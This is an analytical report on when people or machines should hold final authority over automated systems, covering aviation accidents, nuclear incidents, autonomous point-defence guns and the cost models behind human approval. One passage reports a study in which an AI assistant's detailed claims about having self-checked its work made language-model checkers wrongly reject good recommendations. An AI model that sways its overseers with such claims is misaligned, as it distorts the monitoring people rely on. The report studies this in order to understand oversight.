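Unlike Skitka's students, who were too trusting, these people were stubborn. This is probably because Berger's figures cover people who already disagreed with the advice, whereas the students were busy steering and often had no opinion before the aid advised them. Supervisors may therefore overrule the machine too often when they have been following a process closely, and obey it too readily when they have only just started paying attention.

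Berger and colleagues recommend that the person and the AI judge each case separately, and that a second person who has seen neither answer settle any disagreement. In all ten datasets, this beat the usual method of giving people the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. It is a good method for reading scans, but it needs a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, and few emergencies allow time for that.

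### What happens on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, an AI alone and the two together. To compare results across different tasks, the paper divided each difference in performance by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary.

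Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The result depended largely on which one that was. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

In one experiment, people scored 81 per cent at classifying pictures of birds, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. At detecting fake hotel reviews in the same experiment, people scored 55 per cent, the AI again 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. If they are right, a supervisor who is a worse judge than the machine will probably also be bad at choosing when to overrule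 it.

The type of task also mattered. Combinations lost 0.27 on tasks where people chose between fixed options, as a supervisor with a stop button does. They gained 0.19 on tasks such as writing, though that gain could be due to chance. Showing people the AI's explanation or confidence level made no significant difference.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53, but in the 171 results that allowed a comparison with the AI alone, they fell 0.35 below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of a task. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures are less trustworthy than those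 of 2024. The two analyses still agree, which is reassuring because they cover almost entirely different experiments.

Most of these experiments tested ordinary cases in which people had time to think. The supervisor of a dangerous machine is there for rare cases, in which both the machine and the person may do much worse than they do on average.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened and stuck open. Water escaped from the reactor's cooling circuit, and about two minutes later pumps automatically began injecting emergency cooling water. The operators soon cut the flow back sharply.

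They did this because the water level was rising in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the circuit. They had no gauge for the water in the reactor, so they used the tank's level as a guide. They had been trained never to let the tank fill up, because they would then lose control of the pressure. But the level was rising because steam was forming elsewhere in the circuit and pushing water into the tank. A light on the panel also misled them, because it went out when the valve received the signal to close, whether or not the valve had closed.

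About half the core at Three Mile Island melted. The presidential commission that investigated concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if people had left the emergency cooling on. The commission also blamed the operators' training, the control room and the regulator. In 1977, operators at a similar reactor in Ohio had cut back the cooling in the same situation, but nobody passed the lesson on to Three Mile Island.

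A person also stopped the leak. More than two hours into the accident, a supervisor arrived for the next shift. Unlike the operators, he had not spent the night believing that the reactor held too much water. He suspected the relief valve and had them close a second valve behind it.

The US regulator afterwards told plants of this type to generally keep the injection running until the water was at least 50°F (28°C) below its boiling point. This is a sensible compromise because operators can still overrule the automatic system, but only after checking a measurement that would have revealed the 1979 mistake.

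### Überlingen

The collision-avoidance computers on two airliners coordinate by radio so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend. If one crew does the opposite, both planes may climb or both descend, and they could collide.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev with 69 people on board and a cargo Boeing with two pilots were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A Swiss controller, working alone at two screens, noticed them 43 seconds before they collided and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's computer instructed its crew to climb, and the Boeing's computer instructed its crew to descend.

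The Boeing's crew descended, as their computer instructed. The Tupolev's crew also descended because they followed the controller, who repeated his order without knowing about either computer's instruction. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

The Tupolev's crew had some reason to trust the controller, since pilots normally must obey controllers. German investigators found that the international rules on such conflicts were incomplete and partly contradictory. Pilots must now follow the computer even when a controller says otherwise. This is clearly the right rule, because the controller could see more of the sky but did not know which way the Boeing was about to go, while the two planes' computers had already coordinated their directions.

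### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they have blacked out, become disoriented or fixed their attention on a target. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The US Air Force has fitted many of its F-16s with Auto GCAS, a system that takes control at the last moment.

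According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF to Begin Fielding F-16 Collision Avoidance System*, the system compares the aircraft's position with a stored terrain map. It repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up at about five times the force of gravity. The system does nothing as long as that path clears the ground by a set margin. When the path is about to cut into the margin, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot.

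The last moment to pull out of a dive comes early. An F-16 diving at 45 degrees and 200 metres a second needs roughly 300 metres of height to pull out at five times the force of gravity. It loses 140 metres of height every second, so a two-second delay uses another 280 metres.

According to Defence Blog, pilots can override the system, which is useful if, for example, the stored map is wrong. The override does not weaken the protection for an unconscious pilot, who cannot use it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* describes a pilot who passed out during a training manoeuvre and survived because the system rolled the aircraft upright.

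In the latest official count, the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* gives a higher, unofficial count of 12 F-16s and three F-22s. Because the system acts so late, most of these pilots probably would have crashed without it, though nobody can prove that all of them would have. The US Navy now plans to install it on two of its jet types, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

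Acting late also keeps the system from overriding pilots who are right, because a pilot who is flying low on purpose will normally pull up before the system does. If it acted several seconds earlier, it might save a few more aircraft, but it would interrupt normal low flying and tempt pilots to switch it off.

### When the machine should have the last word

A machine should have final authority when a person has no time to check its decision, it can measure the danger reliably, and a needless intervention does little harm. Ground-collision avoidance meets all these conditions, since a needless pull-up usually interrupts the flight for only a few seconds. Collision avoidance between airliners meets them too, and has the advantage of coordinating both aircraft. MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX was very unreliable at measuring the danger because it relied on a single sensor, and its needless interventions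 were deadly.

The machine also needs a good record at the specific task. Auto GCAS made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 test flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. This is strong evidence that the system can pull an aircraft up in time, but it isn't evidence about whether a computer should choose the aircraft's target.

A machine can act by default and still let a person override it. The F-16's automatic pull-up recovers the aircraft unless the pilot deliberately stops it. Airbus's flight protections are stricter, because a pilot cannot exceed their limits just by pulling harder on the stick.

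### What people know that the machine doesn't

The best argument for letting people overrule machines is that people may know something the designers did not anticipate. On 4 November 2010, an engine on Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380 with 469 people on board, burst a few minutes after take-off from Singapore. Fragments tore through the wing and damaged the wiring and fuel system. The cockpit screens filled with fault messages, many of which came with a procedure to follow.

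Some of the messages warned that the fuel was out of balance and called for the crew to transfer fuel between tanks. According to the Australian investigators, the crew decided not to because they were unsure that the fuel system was intact. One of the pilots had gone into the cabin and seen fuel leaking from the wing. The procedure was reasonable for an ordinary imbalance, but here it could have sent good fuel into a damaged tank. The crew landed safely, and nobody was hurt.

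Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning to be false in 1983, is a more famous example. Many minor ones have probably gone unrecorded, because investigators study crashes much more often than flights on which a pilot corrected a fault. Accident reports therefore make human judgement look worse than it is.

But the crew of Flight 32 had unusual advantages. Five pilots were in the cockpit, and they had more than an hour and a half to discuss the damage and test how the aircraft handled. The Tupolev's crew at Überlingen had less than a minute and heard two conflicting instructions.

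Extra information also helps only if the person can use it well. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges who receive algorithmic recommendations, reports that judges often override them. It describes a study of 62 judges which suggests that more skilled judges may be better at picking out what matters from information the algorithm lacks. The sample is small, but the finding fits the experiments with birds and hotel reviews, in which a person's skill at the task determined whether overruling the AI helped.

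### Laws that require a human

A law that puts people in charge of a machine may not protect anybody if they often judge worse than the machine does. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) makes this argument about 41 policies on algorithms that governments use for decisions such as whether to release a defendant before trial. The policies assume that officials can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but Green reviews evidence that they mostly cannot. He concludes that the policies legitimise flawed tools, because an agency can point to the official who checks the tools' output, and shift responsibility from the agency and the vendor to that official.

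Green would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision at all and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The agency would then submit both to public review.

Green's claim about people's abilities is mostly well supported, though people do catch some errors, as Berger's figures show. His claim about legitimacy is harder to establish, because some agencies might have adopted the same tools with no human check at all. His remedy is good either way, since an agency that relies on a safeguard should know whether it works.

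When the safeguard fails, that official may also take the blame, as Elish argued about people near automated systems in general. She compares them to a car's crumple zone, except that they protect the technology and its makers rather than the driver. One of her main cases is Three Mile Island, where early accounts focused more on the operators' errors than on the misleading panel. The Tempe crash also fits her argument, since prosecutors charged the operator and not Uber.

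Courts sometimes look beyond the person closest to an accident. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four managers at the controller's employer over the Überlingen collision. This is weak evidence against Elish's argument, because the court could not have tried the controller, whom a bereaved father had killed three years earlier.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) reply to this kind of criticism in *Humans in the Loop*. They agree that lawmakers often add a person to an automated system without thinking about how the two will work together. But they argue that the person can serve many purposes besides correcting errors, such as justifying a decision, treating the people it affects with dignity, slowing a process down or bearing responsibility. They want lawmakers to specify the purpose and then give the person the training, time and authority the role requires.

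This reply works well where the person has a purpose other than accuracy. A judge who listens to a defendant and explains a sentence may be worth having even if an algorithm predicts reoffending better. The reply is less helpful for dangerous machines, where the person is usually there to correct an error or take over after a failure, and so has to be good at those tasks. Even there, a regulator could require a plant's owner to list the errors its operators are supposed to catch, then test in a simulator how many they catch and how many of the automation's correct actions they overrule.

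## The trade-off between safety and effectiveness

A simulator test of that kind would give two numbers, the share of wrong actions that a supervisor blocks and the share of right ones. With four more, an owner can work out whether a machine should wait for a person's approval at all:

- p is the chance that an action the machine proposes is wrong.
- H is the harm that a wrong action does.
- d is the chance that the person blocks a wrong action.
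- f is the chance that the person blocks a right action or approves it too late.
- B is the benefit lost when that happens.
- c is the cost of reviewing one action.

On average, approval prevents p·d·H of harm per proposed action. It costs (1 − p)·f·B in lost benefit, plus c for the review. Approval therefore pays when

p·d·H > (1 − p)·f·B + c

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a similar calculation for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The result depends on how often the person and the machine each miss a failure or give a false alarm, what each outcome is worth, and how often failures occur.

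Suppose a machine is right 99 per cent of the time, and its supervisor blocks 80 per cent of its wrong actions and 2 per cent of its right ones. Even ignoring the time and expense of review, requiring the supervisor's approval reduces total harm only if a wrong action does more than about two and a half times as much harm as blocking a right one.

The cost of review matters most when errors are rare. Suppose a wrong stroke of a press ruins a $50,000 die, and a worker who spends 30 seconds checking each stroke catches 90 per cent of the wrong ones. At $40 an hour, each check costs about 33 cents. Checking prevents an average of $4.50 in damage per stroke if one stroke in 10,000 is wrong, but only 4.5 cents if one in a million is wrong, which is less than the check costs.

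### The same gun in peacetime and under attack

A hypothetical air-defence gun picks its own targets. In this example, which uses invented numbers, shooting down a friendly aircraft and letting an enemy aircraft through each do 1,000 units of harm. A person who has to approve each shot blocks half of the wrong ones. Because there is so little time, the person also blocks 60 per cent of the right ones or approves them too late. The review itself adds no harm.

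During a heavy attack, 1 per cent of the machine's targets are friendly. Approval then prevents 0.01 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 5 units of harm per target but causes 0.99 × 0.6 × 1,000 = 594. In peacetime, 99 per cent of the targets are friendly, so approval prevents 495 units and causes 6. Approval prevents more harm than it causes when the share of friendly targets is above 0.6/(0.5 + 0.6), or about 55 per cent.

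The same weapon can therefore need human control in peacetime but do less damage without it when under attack. A rule that sets one level of human control for all circumstances will be wrong in some of them.

The formula compares approval only with letting the machine act alone, but the crew could also switch the gun off. The table shows the average loss per target for all three choices.

| | 1 per cent friendly | 99 per cent friendly |
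|---|---|---|
| The gun fires by itself | 10 | 990 |
| A person approves each shot | 599 | 501 |
| The gun is off | 990 | 10 |

In peacetime, this hurried approver is better than no approver but much worse than switching the system off. A person who blocks right shots more often than wrong ones can never do better than both alternatives, whatever the mix of targets. Approval is worth having in peacetime because the person usually has time to do it well, for instance by calling the aircraft on the radio. If the person blocked 99.5 per cent of wrong shots and only 5 per cent of right ones, the loss would fall to about 5.5 units, and approval would be the best choice.

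A veto gives different results because the gun fires if the person is slow. Suppose most of the lost shots were late approvals, and the person would wrongly veto only 5 per cent of right shots but would also stop fewer wrong shots, say 20 per cent. On these numbers, a veto beats both alternatives when between about 20 and 54 per cent of the targets are friendly, so it suits situations where nobody can be confident whether a target is friendly.

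The result also assumes that a wrong shot and a missed one do equal harm. Under attack, human approval would be worthwhile if a wrong shot did about 120 times as much harm as a missed one. That is possible if the wrong shot would hit an airliner carrying 300 people and the missed one would let a small drone hit a shed.

### Why catching more faults means more false stops

Signal detection theory explains why a more suspicious supervisor also makes more false stops. Signs of trouble are stronger on average when a machine has a fault, but they vary, so a healthy machine sometimes shakes and a failing one sometimes runs smoothly. The supervisor has to stop the machine whenever the signs exceed some threshold. A more suspicious supervisor sets a lower threshold, which healthy machines exceed more often.

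The theory separates this threshold from sensitivity, which is the distance in standard deviations between the average signs from a faulty machine and from a healthy one. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring AI systems as a task of this kind. In the table, both sets of signs are assumed to follow bell curves of the same width, and the threshold is the number of standard deviations above a healthy machine's average.

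| Threshold | False stops | Faults missed at sensitivity 2 | Faults missed at sensitivity 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 per cent | 50 per cent | 16 per cent |
| 1.5 | 7 per cent | 31 per cent | 7 per cent |
| 1 | 16 per cent | 16 per cent | 2 per cent |
| 0.5 | 31 per cent | 7 per cent | 1 per cent |

Supervisors who are told to be more careful miss fewer faults but make more false stops (lower rows of the table). Reducing both errors requires better evidence, such as readings from a second sensor. If the second sensor is as good as the first and fails independently, the two together have about 1.4 times the sensitivity of one.

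False stops usually outnumber caught faults because most machines work properly most of the time. If one run in 1,000 has a fault, a supervisor with a threshold of 1 and a sensitivity of 2 makes about 190 false stops for every fault caught.

The best threshold depends on the same quantities as the approval formula. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) applies the theory to an autonomous weapon and gives the threshold that maximizes expected value. In the symbols above, the person should block an action when the evidence is at least (1 − p)·B/(p·H) times as likely if the action is wrong as if it is right. For the gun, this threshold is 99 under attack and 1/99 in peacetime.

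Under attack, a supervisor with a sensitivity of 2 who followed this rule perfectly would block about 10 per cent of wrong shots and one right shot in 2,000. This would save only about half a unit per target, and the saving would disappear if the review delayed even one more right shot in 2,000 until it was too late. A slow approval step is therefore hard to justify under attack, even when the supervisor follows the rule perfectly.

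*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) points out that an overall accuracy score for people who use AI advice does not reveal their threshold. The same is true of supervisors who can stop a machine. One who misses 20 faults and makes no false stops has the same accuracy as one who makes 20 false stops and misses no faults, but the difference would matter greatly in a chemical plant.

A checker's threshold for rejecting something can also shift for bad reasons. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check an AI assistant's restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Half the recommendations broke one of the user's requirements, and the reviews always contained the evidence. The researchers varied how thoroughly the assistant claimed to have checked its own work. The models rejected at least 99 per cent of the bad recommendations regardless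 of these claims. But as the claims grew more detailed, the share of good recommendations that the most susceptible model rejected rose from 58 to 96 per cent.

Labelling each review with the restaurant it described greatly reduced these false rejections, and the two most advanced models hardly changed their behaviour. The experiment is a clear example of an overseer becoming much more suspicious with almost no gain in safety, though it does not show how people would react.

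### Why pilots rarely go around

People also have to be willing to stop, and they may demand stronger evidence when stopping is expensive. Airline landings provide unusually good data on this. An approach is stable if the aircraft is on the right path, at the right speed and set up for landing by a certain height, often 1,000 or 500 feet. If it is unstable, airlines generally require the crew to go around: abandon the landing, climb and try again.

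Crews rarely go around from an unstable approach. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) reports that about 4 per cent of approaches are unstable and that crews go around from only about 3 per cent of those. In 10,000 approaches, that is about 400 unstable ones and 12 go-arounds. AIN's *Aircraft Go-arounds Are a Normal and Expected Outcome* (2026) cites federal data that put the rate at 3 to 5 per cent.

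A go-around uses fuel, delays passengers and carries its own risks. Crews seldom fly go-arounds, and they told researchers that about one in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. Blajev and Curtis accept that a crew should go around only when continuing is riskier.

Their survey of 2,340 pilots suggests, however, that these costs explain only a small part of the problem. Pilots who had recently experienced both a go-around and an unstable landing recalled one of the two, chosen at random. Those recalling a go-around rated the risk of the approach at 4.2 out of 6, compared with 2.4 for those recalling a landing. Ratings of the influence of commercial pressure differed much less, at 1.4 and 1.6 out of 4, as did reluctance to deal with the demands of a go-around. Both groups were equally confident that they could fly a go-around.

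Most pilots therefore seem to have landed because they didn't think the approach was dangerous. This is based on their own recollections, though, and a safe landing probably makes an approach seem less risky afterwards. The drawbacks of going around may also affect the decision indirectly, by making a pilot more willing to believe the approach is fine.

A pilot who continues an unstable approach will probably land safely on any one occasion. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Unstable Approaches Continued to Landing* (2026), a notice to British operators, calls the practice "insidious" because crews and airlines can take an uneventful landing as proof that the margin was acceptable. The regulator says the practice makes a later adverse event 80 to 100 times more likely. Most of these events are hard or long landings and tail strikes. The comparison is presumably with stable approaches, but a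 crew deciding whether to continue needs a comparison with going around.

The regulator wants captains to go around by default and to continue only if they can identify a specific hazard that makes going around riskier. This is a good rule because captains must justify continuing. The regulator also wants airlines to assure crews that they will never penalise a go-around. Blajev and Curtis think automatic alerts for unstable approaches could be the most effective measure. A couple of airlines told them off the record that their crews comply nearly 100 per cent of the time, so low compliance elsewhere is probably not inevitable.

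### A pause instead of a stop

Designers can also make stopping less disruptive. Herrmann argues that people avoid emergency stops because restarting the system may be slow and expensive, which is one reason he proposes temporary pauses as an option between a complete shutdown and doing nothing. In one of his examples, a lorry's automatic braking system can brake unnecessarily when a car joins the motorway close in front. Some drivers switch the system off where cars join and occasionally forget to switch it back on. He suggests a button that pauses the system for a set time, after which it resumes by itself and signals that it has done so.

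A pause that does little harm is justified on much weaker evidence than a shutdown. If a wrong action would do 1,000 units of harm and a needless shutdown would do 250, a supervisor should shut the machine down only when the chance of a fault exceeds 20 per cent (250/1,250). If a needless pause would do 10 units of harm, the supervisor should pause the machine when the chance exceeds about 1 per cent (10/1,010). During the pause, the supervisor can gather more evidence by checking another gauge or calling a colleague, so pausing can reduce missed faults without a matching rise in needless shutdowns.

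The proposal is sensible but untested. Herrmann offers no measurements of how often people avoid emergency stops or whether they would use a pause instead. Go-arounds give some reason to doubt that they would, because crews seldom choose one even though it is temporary and the aircraft usually returns to the same runway within about a quarter of an hour. A pause also has to be safe in itself. A lorry driver who pauses the automatic braking will not have its protection if the traffic ahead suddenly stops.

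### The argument from competition

Pausing is also dangerous if an opponent keeps going. Many people who want to remove human approval from weapons and cyber defence argue that an opponent that doesn't require it will act faster and win.

An opinion article on machine-speed warfare in The Cipher Brief (2026) argues that requiring a person to decide slows a military down. Each side in a conflict repeatedly observes, interprets, decides and acts. AI can cut the time for observing and interpreting to almost nothing, but if a person has to decide, each cycle still has to wait for that decision. An opponent who lets a machine decide can go through the cycle many times faster.

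The article's main case is cyber defence. It cites an industry tracker showing that the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack using it fell from about a year in 2021 to less than a day in 2026. The tracker projects that it will fall to one minute by 2028. AI tools can now both find a flaw and write a patch for it, but attackers gain time while a person reviews the patch.

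Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported that British defence officials were considering dropping the requirement that humans always choose targets. One said that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". In the same report, a senior American special operations officer urged troops to be careful that AI uses violence only where they intend it.

In the approval formula, a faster opponent raises f, because more of the right actions come too late, and may also raise B. It does not change how often the machine is wrong or how much harm a wrong action does. The argument is therefore strongest where lateness causes by far the largest loss.

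A mass drone attack may leave too little time for a person to respond. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief on the war in Ukraine argues that requiring a person to approve every interception in such an attack can lead to more deaths than letting the interceptors fire under rules set beforehand.

The same article proposes keeping human approval for slower, high-stakes decisions, where speed matters much less. A bridge, for example, will not move in the next hour. If a drone takes 20 minutes to reach it, a person can spend two of those minutes reviewing the strike without delaying it. More reviewers can also help. One Ukrainian system identifies up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, or about one every 50 seconds. That would overwhelm a single reviewer, but ten working at once would have about eight minutes per asset.

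The cyber case is also weaker at present than the tracker's figures suggest. They measure the first attack anywhere in the world, and most organisations will not be the first victim. A ten-minute review takes less than 1 per cent of a day, while testing a repair and installing it on thousands of computers can take much longer. Removing the review helps only when the review is delaying the repair, as it will be if the forecast of one minute proves correct.

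If reviewers block almost no wrong actions, however long they take, d is close to zero and their approval only adds delay. The article on machine-speed warfare describes Microsoft's "digital escorts", American staff who entered code changes into government systems for more skilled engineers in China, often without understanding the changes. It recommends that organisations either make the review genuine, by slowing the system or narrowing its scope, or admit that the decisions are automated.

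A faster machine also makes more errors in the same amount of time. A machine that is wrong 1 per cent of the time makes an error about every 17 hours if it acts six times an hour, and six errors an hour if it acts 600 times an hour. Such errors can lose a lot of money before anyone understands them, as happened with Knight Capital's trading program. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. CrowdStrike has since released such updates in stages, which is slightly slower but means that an error reaches fewer computers.

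Whether people can undo an error may matter more than how fast the opponent is. Suppose an AI tool's repairs are wrong 2 per cent of the time and a reviewer catches 80 per cent of the wrong ones. If a wrong repair does no more harm than a late one, review reduces total harm only if it makes fewer than about 1.6 per cent of good repairs late. If a wrong repair does 50 times as much harm as a late one, review reduces total harm even if it makes 80 per cent of good repairs late. Both Cipher Brief articles reject a single rule for every case, and the one on machine-speed warfare calls for separating reversible actions from irreversible ones.

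If both sides accept the argument from competition and remove human approval, neither gains an advantage in speed over the other, and both suffer more of their own machines' errors. An agreement to keep human approval could leave both better off, but it would be hard to verify, because an outside observer of a missile launch cannot tell whether a person approved it.

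## Point defence: when only seconds remain

Point defence is the short-range defence of one ship, vehicle or site against a weapon about to hit it. A crew that had to approve each shot would often fire too late, so navies let some guns fire by themselves. People still control these guns, but they have to exercise most of that control before an attack begins.

### How long a ship has

Some anti-ship missiles fly only a few metres above the waves, where the curve of the earth hides them from the ship's radar until they are close. The distance at which the radar can first detect one depends on two heights, both in metres:

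distance in km ≈ 4.12 × (√antenna height + √missile height)

The formula adds the distance from the antenna to the horizon and the distance from the missile to the horizon. Geometry alone would give a coefficient of 3.57 instead of 4.12, but the atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downwards, which extends their reach.

With the antenna at 20 metres and the missile at 5 metres, the distance is about 27.6 km. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, covers this in 92 seconds, and one flying at 900 metres a second takes 31. Doubling the antenna's height to 40 metres adds only about 25 seconds against the slower missile and less than 9 against the faster one.

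The crew has ninety-two seconds to approve a shot only in the best case. Waves also reflect radar, so the missile may come well inside the horizon before anyone detects it. Several missiles may arrive together, and the crew may spend the early part of the attack firing longer-range interceptors.

The ship's gun is the last defence, with a useful range of about 2 km. The slower missile crosses those 2 km in 6.7 seconds and the faster one in 2.2. The gun must also break the missile up far enough away that the wreckage doesn't hit the ship. If that minimum distance is 500 metres, the gun has 5 seconds against the slower missile and 1.7 against the faster one.

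Drivers in the studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled needed an average of 2.7 seconds to take over a car. The faster missile travels 2.4 km in that time, farther than the gun can reach. In January 2024, a missile from Yemen came within about a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's gun shot it down, according to US officials at the time. At 300 metres a second, it was a little over five seconds from impact.

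Tank crews have even less time. A rocket-propelled grenade flying at 300 metres a second from 100 metres away arrives in a third of a second. People take about a fifth of a second to press a button when a light flashes, even when they don't have to decide whether to press it.

### How Phalanx and Trophy work

The gun on the Gravely was a Phalanx, which the US Navy has used since 1980. It has six rotating barrels, a search radar and a tracking radar. A computer checks whether each object the search radar finds is coming closer, is moving within set speed limits and could hit the ship. If all three are true, the tracking radar follows the object and the gun fires at up to 75 rounds a second. The radar also tracks the bullets, and the computer corrects the aim by the gap between them and the target. When the target is no longer a threat, the system searches for the next one.

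The Phalanx cannot tell friend from foe. A friendly jet flying fast towards the ship can meet the same conditions for firing as a missile. Firing at the wrong object also wastes limited ammunition. A magazine of about 1,550 rounds lasts only about 20 seconds at the highest rate of fire.

Trophy, an Israeli system that protects tanks and other armoured vehicles, works in a similar way at much shorter range. Radar panels around the vehicle detect an incoming rocket or missile, and a computer works out whether it will hit. A launcher on the vehicle fires a burst of metal at the projectile only if it is going to hit.

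The crew of a Phalanx or Trophy system switches it on, sets its limits and can order it to hold fire. In manual mode, a Phalanx finds and tracks the target, but an operator has to press a button before it fires. In automatic mode, it fires unless somebody stops it. The operator might hold fire when the ship's own helicopter is coming back to land. Trophy's fragments could injure soldiers on foot, so a tank crew has to either keep them at a distance or switch the system off.

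### The decision to switch it on

Nobody can judge and veto a burst in two seconds, so a sailor watching a Phalanx in automatic mode is formally on the loop but effectively out of the loop for the individual shot. The crew is in the loop earlier, when deciding whether to put the gun in automatic mode.

For that decision, the crew must judge whether anything that flies fast towards the ship in the next few hours is likely to be a missile, rather than whether a particular object is one. People can do this reasonably well because they have time to read intelligence reports, check flight plans and talk to other ships. In the earlier cost model, they are estimating the share of friendly targets. They can also lower that share by telling friendly aircraft to stay away or to approach slowly along an agreed route.

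Requiring human approval for every burst would mostly be for show, because a sailor with two seconds would either approve whatever the screen displayed or press the button too late. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). She was talking about AI that recommends targets, where people may have minutes to decide.

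Control in advance works only if the crew can predict what the gun will do. The Phalanx's conditions are simple enough for a crew to work out which objects will meet them. Software that has learned to recognise targets from examples is harder to predict. Joseph Chapa, a scholar of military ethics, told the same hearing that small changes in the input to such systems can change the output substantially. A crew needs to know what the software will treat as a target to make a sound decision about when to switch it on.

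### Failures in both directions

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx was on standby and never fired. The crew had tracked the jet on radar and radioed it twice, but Iraq was not hostile to the United States and Iraqi aircraft often flew over the Gulf. The ship's radar did not pick up the missiles, and a lookout saw the first one only seconds before it hit.

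Automatic mode might not have saved the Stark. Its only Phalanx was near the stern and the missiles came from ahead, so the ship's superstructure probably blocked the gun's view. The captain could have turned the ship to unblock it, but only if he had recognised the danger earlier.

The Stark's crew waited for clear evidence of an attack, as a careful supervisor usually should. With a sea-skimming missile, that evidence may come too late to use. A crew therefore has to switch the gun to automatic on suspicion, and accept that most such suspicions will be wrong.

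The opposite failure occurred in June 1996, during an exercise in the Pacific. An American A-6 attack aircraft was towing a target for ships to shoot at in practice. The Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer Yuugiri locked on to the aircraft instead and shot it down. Both crew members ejected and survived. Investigators concluded that an officer on the destroyer had given the order to fire before the aircraft was out of the gun's range. Since a person had approved the firing, a rule requiring approval would not have prevented the accident.

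Phalanx guns have also hit other ships. In a 1989 exercise, the gun on USS El Paso shot down a target drone and then fired again as the drone fell. Some of the rounds hit USS Iwo Jima and killed an officer. During the 1991 Gulf War, the gun on USS Jarrett was in automatic mode when it fired at chaff, a cloud of metal strips that the battleship Missouri had released to confuse an incoming missile. Several rounds hit the Missouri, but nobody died.

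These accidents are too few to show how often a crew should leave the gun in automatic mode, and nobody publishes how many hours such guns spend switched on. They do suggest that a crew can reduce the danger to other ships by blocking the gun from firing in their direction. This would have helped in 1989 and 1991, and it doesn't slow the gun's response to a missile from anywhere else.

### The American rule and its exception

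US policy gives point defence special treatment. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three to approve it again before the armed forces field it. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". A Phalanx in automatic mode meets this definition.

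The directive exempts point defence from the senior review if the weapon meets four conditions:

- An operator supervises it and can step in to end an engagement.
- It selects "materiel" targets, meaning objects rather than people.
- It provides local defence against attempted "time-critical or saturation attacks", in which there is too little time or there are too many incoming weapons.
- It protects a base with people in it, or a ship, vehicle or aircraft with people on board.

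The directive's other rules still apply to an exempt weapon. It needs realistic testing, controls that trained operators can readily understand, and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. If it cannot finish an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, it must stop or get further input from the operator. Officials should also document why a weapon qualifies for the exemption.

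Supervision adds little protection against a single wrong burst, because the operator can normally stop the gun only after it has fired. The operator can still keep a malfunction from lasting long. The limits on time, area and type of target are more useful, because they work even if the operator is slow.

Parts of the exemption cover much more than a ship's gun. The weapon can be away from the base it defends if a network connects them. A separate clause exempts supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, with no mention of time-critical attacks. The case for this clause is weaker because waiting for approval may mean losing an expensive machine, but not a crew.

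All weapons under the directive must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This standard has no formal definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. In 2016 American diplomats told the United Nations that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level depends on the circumstances. That is reasonable, because the same gun may need human approval to fire in peacetime but have to fire automatically under attack. But the vagueness makes it very hard to show that anyone has broken the rule.

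Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official said the directive maintains that "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. This is true only if switching the weapon on counts as being in the loop, because the directive allows a weapon to fire individual shots without human approval.

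#### The update that was due in September 2026

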